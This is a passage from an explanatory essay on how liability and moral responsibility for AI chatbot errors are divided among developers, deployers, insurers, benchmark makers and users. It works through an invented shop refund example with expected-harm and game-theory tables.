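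In 2025, the business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic made the customer responsible for evaluating output, including by human review where appropriate, and generally capped the developer's liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, a shop that paid $6,000 a year and lost $50,000 through wrong refund answers would bear at least $44,000 of the loss itself, even if it proved that the developer had broken the contract. The shop's customers never agreed to these terms, so the cap does not limit what they can claim from the shop.

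Both developers also promised to defend paying business customers against certain claims by outsiders, a promise known as an indemnity. It covered claims that the service or its output infringed intellectual property, such as copyright, but not claims that an answer was false, defamatory or harmful to someone who relied on it. OpenAI's terms also required the business to indemnify OpenAI against claims arising from the application the business had built.

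Developers had a commercial reason to offer the copyright indemnity, since customers feared lawsuits over training data they had not chosen. A promise to cover false answers would be harder to price, because the number of errors depends partly on the deployer's documents, instructions and staff. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small shop will usually have to accept the standard ones and look for insurance.

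### Insurance cover and exclusions

Ordinary business insurance policies may cover a chatbot's errors without mentioning AI. General liability insurance usually pays for physical injury, property damage and some kinds of defamation, while professional liability insurance can pay for a client's financial loss. The wording often predates chatbots, so neither the insurer nor the policyholder can be sure how a court would apply it.

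Insurers have begun to remove this uncertainty by excluding AI. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and defamation arising from generative AI, while a narrower one keeps the cover for injury and property damage. In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. A deployer whose policy contains such a clause may have neither insurance nor an indemnity for a false answer.

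Specialist cover is also available. In 2025, Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays legal costs and damages when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The policy could help a deployer whose assistant starts inventing more answers after a model update. It would be less useful if the assistant had always been wrong 5% of the time and one of those errors caused a large loss, because its performance would not have declined.

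An insurer that pays for errors has a reason to test the product before covering it and to charge less for safer designs. It needs error rates to do this well, but Annex XII does not require developers to give them to deployers.

### Regulated professionals

Some professionals must answer for a chatbot's errors under rules that apply to all their work. FINRA, which supervises US brokerage firms, reminded its members in June 2024 that its existing rules cover generative AI, whether a firm builds a tool or gets it from a supplier. Those rules require a firm to supervise its business adequately and to avoid false or misleading communications with customers, including those written by a model.

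FINRA's December 2025 oversight report warns specifically about hallucinations, in which a model may misstate rules or client and market data while presenting the result as fact. It suggests testing, monitoring, human review, and logs of prompts and outputs. The report creates no new obligations, but a firm that ignored it would find it harder to defend its supervision as reasonable.

This approach covers errors that the AI Act's high-risk rules do not. FINRA's rules apply to a brokerage firm's support chatbot because of who operates it, even if it only answers routine questions. But the rules bind the firm rather than the developer, so the firm has to use its contract to get any information it needs about the model.

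| Party | Main duty or liability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark maker | The AI Act sets no rule for scoring errors or abstentions | Scores can still reward guessing |
| Developer | Explain the model's limitations to companies building on it; compensate people for injury from a defective product | No required error rate; indemnities omit false answers |
| Deployer of an ordinary chatbot | Make clear that it is AI; follow general contract, consumer and negligence law | No specific accuracy duty under the AI Act |
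| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow instructions, provide competent oversight, monitor and keep logs | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Professional user | Check and supervise work under professional rules | Little right to information from the developer |
| Insurer | Pay for the losses the policy covers | New exclusions can remove AI errors |
| End user | Check output where the terms require it | Often lacks the means to check, and the product directive omits pure financial loss |

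## How responsibility can be divided among the parties

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against confusing responsibility with legal liability, because focusing on who must pay compensation leaves out other parts of responsibility, such as having to answer for what one did. The difference matters most for benchmark makers, who influence how models behave but owe users no legal duty, and for errors too small for anyone to sue over.

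### Four grounds for responsibility

The most obvious ground for assigning responsibility is control over the cause. A party shares responsibility for a harm if it could have prevented that harm by making a different choice that was open to it. In the invented refund example, the developer could have trained the model to abstain more often, and the shop could have put the deadline in its documents, so both share responsibility for "60 days". But this premise includes almost everyone, since the customer could have phoned the shop and the company that rents out the servers could have refused the developer's business. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts that being one cause of an outcome does not make someone its main cause. To single out a party, we must also judge what we expect of someone in that position. An oil executive may contribute less to a spill than the workers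 on the rig, but he is still one of its most important causes if he neglected his duty.

Knowledge of the risk can help to rank the parties by responsibility. A party that knows or should know that its conduct may harm others has to take reasonable precautions. Developers know that their models invent facts, and *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) considers it very hard for them to claim otherwise. They need not have foreseen the particular answer. In Thompson's view, it is enough that an executive should have known such mistakes were probable.

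But nearly everyone now knows that chatbots make mistakes, including the shop and any customer who has read the notice on the page, so this ground seems to make them responsible too. The best reply is that the developer's knowledge is much more useful, because its test results show which kinds of question go wrong, while the customer knows only that some answers are false. This reply could give developers a reason to test less, which is why Thompson does not excuse deliberate or negligent ignorance.

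A third argument is that businesses that profit from an activity should bear the losses it regularly causes, and developers and deployers profit from chatbots that answer readily. This supports enterprise liability, under which a business pays for the typical harms of its activity even if nobody was careless. But profit is a poor guide to fault. The server company earns money from every answer but has no influence over the content, while a research institute that gives its model away earns nothing from the shop, even though it chose the training. Users also benefit, often without paying. Benefit is therefore a better reason to make a company pay compensation than to blame it.

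The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), started from the aim of reducing the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. A party that must pay for a harm will take any precaution that costs less than the harm. The law should therefore put the cost on the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, which he called the cheapest cost avoider. The rule does not require anyone to have behaved badly, so it can work even where blame is hard to trace. But it can be unfair, because it may leave the loss with an innocent customer who could have checked the answer more cheaply than the company could have improved the product. This is why Calabresi treated justice as a separate requirement.

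### Many hands

Thompson gave the "problem of many hands" its name in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The problem is that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. He thinks blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone collectively, distorts the idea of responsibility. He prefers to ask whether each person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

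The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in 1996, because teams write programs together and use components from other organisations. She listed it among four barriers to accountability. The other three were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, argues that machine learning raises new difficulties at each barrier. Air Canada blamed the computer when it implied that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A developer treats a bug as inevitable when it cites the theorems about pretraining to excuse a finished product.

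The problem is easy to exaggerate. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) argues that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that joint action leaves gaps in individual responsibility. Often the parties are responsible for different things. The developer is responsible for the model's tendency to guess when documents lack information, and the shop for leaving the information out.

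### Responsibility along a supply chain

The problem of many hands is harder to deal with when the people involved work for separate companies. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe AI products as chains in which each company controls its own part and supplies it to others as a service. A company can usually see the businesses it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones beyond them, but little further. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon. The developer does not know that the shop's returns page lacks a deadline, and the shop does not know how the developer rewarded abstention. Assessing the risk of an invented deadline requires both facts, so perhaps nobody in the chain could have assessed it properly. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that commercial secrecy probably keeps companies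 from sharing what they know, and that some risks arise only when the parts are combined.

The developer also has more power than the shop. The shop depends heavily on the developer, which has many other customers and can therefore refuse to negotiate its terms. The model runs on servers the developer controls, so the developer can change or withdraw it after the shop has built a product on it. A company that sold software on a disc lost most of that control at the sale. Yet developers' contracts disclaim responsibility for what happens in use, and data protection law tends to treat the developer's customer, here the shop, as the dominant party. Cobbe and colleagues think the facts should count for more than the contract, as the EU's highest court has held in data protection cases.

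They would allocate accountability by asking what each company does for the others and which functions determine the outcome. A company that only stores the shop's web pages would then bear very little responsibility. This is more a direction for research than a method, and they say they offer no concrete suggestions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* goes slightly further and names four criteria: contribution, knowledge, control and the capacity to prevent harm. Both approaches require knowing who supplies whom, but *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers have documented relatively little about these relationships.

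It would be simpler to make one company liable to the injured person, whatever happened further up the chain. According to a review of Cobbe and colleagues' work, published in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the involvement of many parties has already prompted arguments for strict or enterprise liability. The customer could then claim from the shop without knowing that the developer exists. The shop would still have to recover the developer's share, and its contract may prevent that.

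### Blaming the nearest person

The last party in a chain of companies is often one identifiable person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure can fall on someone who had little control over an automated system. The title compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

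Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters.

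Chatbots can put people in a similar position. Suppose the shop employs someone to approve 200 of the assistant's replies an hour but doesn't give her the refund policy. She could not have known that "60 days" was wrong, but her name is on the approval. Rules that exempt a system from stricter duties because a human reviews its output carry the same risk.

The idea does not excuse everyone close to an error. Unlike the shop's reviewer, a lawyer who files invented cases is still responsible, because the lawyer could have found the error and had the authority to act on it.

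### The refund example with numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Customers ask the shop's assistant questions about refunds, and the shop's documents answer only some of them. The average harm per question is

expected harm = chance of a wrong answer shown × chance the user relies on it × loss

At first, the model never abstains and gives a wrong answer 60% of the time. Customers rely on 80% of the wrong answers, and each one who does so loses a refund of $125. The expected harm is 0.6 × 0.8 × $125, or $60. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time:

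| Change | Wrong answer shown | User relies on it | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% | $60 |
| The developer trains the model to abstain | 15% | 80% | $15 |
| The shop tells the model to decline if the documents give no answer | 20% | 80% | $20 |
| The shop displays the relevant passage beside the answer | 60% | 40% | $30 |

These effects depend on one another. Suppose the shop, annoyed by replies of "I don't know", instructs the model always to answer. This can cancel the developer's training completely:

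| Model | "Always answer" | No instruction | "Decline if the documents give no answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $60 | $60 | $20 |
| Trained to abstain | $60 | $15 | $10 |

Real models can behave in this way, as GPT-5-mini did when it almost stopped abstaining on SimpleQA after an instruction to guess.

When a shop instructs an ordinary model to always answer, the shop can say that removing the instruction would have changed nothing, since the model guesses anyway, and the developer can say that better training would have changed nothing, because the instruction would have overridden it. Both are right, yet together they could have avoided $45 of harm per question. Thompson discusses the same excuse among officials who claim that someone else would have done what they did. If the excuse worked for one official, it would work for all of them, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore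 counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other action sufficient to produce the outcome. By that test, both companies caused the harm.

Exact shares are harder to justify. Training saves $45 per question if the page shows only the answer, but $22.50 if the page also displays the relevant passage. The passage saves $30 with the ordinary model and $7.50 with the trained one. Averaging each measure's saving over the two orders in which they could be added, a method called the Shapley value, gives $33.75 for training and $18.75 for the passage, for a total of $52.50. This divides the effect consistently, but it doesn't reflect what each company knew or what its precaution would have cost.

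Suppose the trained model abstains on half the questions and staff answer those at $5 each. That adds $2.50 per question, but the total cost still falls from $60 to $17.50. The shop can fix the missing deadline alone much more cheaply, by spending ten minutes adding a sentence to its returns page. If 1,000 customers each spent five minutes checking instead, they would spend about 83 hours in total. The developer cannot write the sentence because it does not know the deadline.

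The answer changes if the harm is described more broadly. Thousands of shops have gaps in their documents that they have not noticed, and one round of training could make the model less likely to fill any of them with a guess. The shop is the cheapest cost avoider for this missing deadline, and the developer may well be the cheapest for the general habit of inventing values that a document does not contain. The other parties also differ in what they can do:

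| Party | Controls | Usually knows | Can cheaply change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Its own text or examples | Whether its text is accurate, but not how a model will use it | Errors in its own text |
| Benchmark maker | Questions and scoring rule | How the score treats errors and abstentions | Whether it reports the two separately |
| Developer | Training and the model's default behaviour | Error rates in its own tests, but not each deployer's documents | What it tells deployers about errors and updates |
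| Deployer | Documents, instructions, page design and access to staff | Its own policies and customers' complaints | Missing facts, and instructions that forbid "I don't know" |
| Professional user | What goes into the finished work | The subject and the stakes | Whether to check a source before signing |
| End user | Whether to act on the answer | Personal stakes | Whether to ask a person before a costly decision |

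Data suppliers have a particularly weak connection to invented answers. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) explains that models generally do not copy text from any particular work and may make up something new each time.

### A legal duty of truthfulness

Some errors do too little harm for anyone to bring a claim, even when it is clear who is responsible. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, use the term "careless speech" for confident answers that contain subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications or bias. They compare the harm to environmental damage because it builds up slowly and no single victim can easily identify it.

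Wachter and colleagues searched EU law for duties to tell the truth and found only limited ones, for groups such as scientists, schools and certain professions. The most promising precedent was a 2013 German ruling about Google's autocomplete, which had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" beside a businessman's name. Germany's highest civil court held Google responsible because users expect such suggestions to have some real connection to the name, even if they reflect only what other people searched for. But Google had to act only after learning of the problem, and the case concerned a person's reputation. They accept that the ruling does not establish a general duty.

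They therefore propose a new duty to minimise careless speech, which would apply to developers and to companies that sell applications built on their models. Developers would have to align their models with reliable evidence and draw on a range of sources, instead of favouring whatever the training text repeats most often. They would also report publicly on how they do this and involve the public on contested topics. Wachter and colleagues argue that voluntary measures are not enough, because developers build safeguards mainly to reduce their own liability.

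Others doubt that a broad duty is wise. At an earlier expert meeting, reported in *Regulating Large Language Models* (2024), participants generally preferred to look at specific risks in particular sectors. According to the report, rules that dictate how to identify "misinformation" would face serious free-speech challenges under the US First Amendment. One participant thought companies already have good reason to improve truthfulness because business customers will pay for it. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour standards of truthfulness but fear that political interests could capture the bodies that apply them, leading to censorship and propaganda.

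Wachter and colleagues try to avoid this danger by proposing to regulate how developers investigate and justify claims, so that no single body decides what is true. This helps, but somebody would still have to decide whether a model's sources were representative enough. Anyone challenging the duty on free speech grounds would also have to establish whose rights it restricts. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers the possible rights of chatbots, users and developers separately.

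Another objection is that existing law is sufficient. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that false accusations by language models require no new legal category, because defamation law can treat the errors of a carelessly designed machine like human mistakes. That is plausible in cases like that of the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT called a murderer. But defamation law does not address the gap that concerns Wachter and colleagues, since most careless speech damages nobody's reputation.

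A wider range of sources would not have prevented the refund error either, because only the shop knew its deadline, so the model needed to abstain. Wachter and colleagues wrote that language models have no internal conception of confidence, but later experiments, such as those with GPT-5 mini, found usable though imperfect signals of uncertainty. A narrower duty could require developers to train models to act on those signals and to publish the models' error and abstention rates. Regulators could test compliance without ruling on contested truths, although they would still need questions with agreed answers. This duty would do little about the biased or oversimplified answers that worry Wachter and colleagues most.

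### Benchmark makers and the cost of ranking lower

A benchmark maker never deals with the shop's customer, and no particular wrong answer can be traced to its scoring rule, but it influences which models developers build and promote. Under Thompson's idea of design responsibility, people who know that a structure produces harm and have the power to change it are responsible if they leave it alone. Guessing raises an accuracy score, so a benchmark maker that knows this and can easily report errors separately has some moral responsibility for the incentive to guess. It has less if others misuse its work, as when developers quote only the accuracy figure from SimpleQA.

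Developers can reply that competition leaves them no choice. Suppose two of them each decide whether to release a cautious model or one that guesses, and buyers look mainly at accuracy rankings. The cells give invented annual profits, with developer A's first:

| | B is cautious | B guesses |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 6, 6 | 3, 8 |
| A guesses | 8, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each developer earns more by guessing, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both were cautious. A ranking that penalised errors could change this incentive. If a developer that guessed against a cautious rival then earned 5 instead of 8, and a cautious developer with a guessing rival earned 6 instead of 3, each would earn more by being cautious, whatever the other did.

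A developer in the first situation is under pressure, but Thompson would not accept "we had no choice" as an excuse. He uses Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. Having only bad options does not remove responsibility, though it limits blame to the options that were realistically available. A developer might lose too many customers if it released only a very cautious model, but it could still publish its error rate beside its accuracy or let deployers choose how cautious the model should be. OpenAI's release of the more cautious GPT-5-mini suggests that a developer can sometimes bear a lower accuracy score.

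No single developer can change the rankings, so Thompson's remedy for organisations may be useful. He would make a named body responsible for finding and correcting faults in the structure, so that people know whom to blame if the faults remain. The body needs to be independent and well informed, but these requirements can conflict. The people who know most about how scores affect training work for the developers, and an outside body may depend on developers for access or money.

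### What users can fairly be asked to do

The case for leaving users some responsibility is stronger than the idea of the moral crumple zone may suggest. Only the user knows whether an answer will settle a pub quiz or a medical decision, and only the user decides to act on it. If companies had to pay for every careless use of an answer, they would have reason to withhold many answers that are correct and useful. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes extending accountability to suppliers without reducing the responsibility of the organisations that use AI.

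How much checking is reasonable depends on what the user has been led to believe. If checking costs k, always reveals an error and prevents a loss L, it is worthwhile when the user's estimate of the chance of error is above

k/L

Suppose the customer values the time needed to contact the shop at $2. With $125 at stake, checking is worthwhile if she thinks the answer has more than a 1.6% chance of being wrong. That threshold is low enough that anyone who remembered the notice that chatbots make mistakes might check. But the answer appeared on the shop's own site, concerned its own policy and contained no hedge. She could reasonably have put the risk below 1%, even though the true rate in the example was 60%. The shop created that impression, so it has a weak case for blaming her.

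If the assistant had told the customer that the documents gave no deadline and offered to pass her question to staff, and she had ignored that and assumed she had 60 days, she would bear most of the responsibility for her loss.
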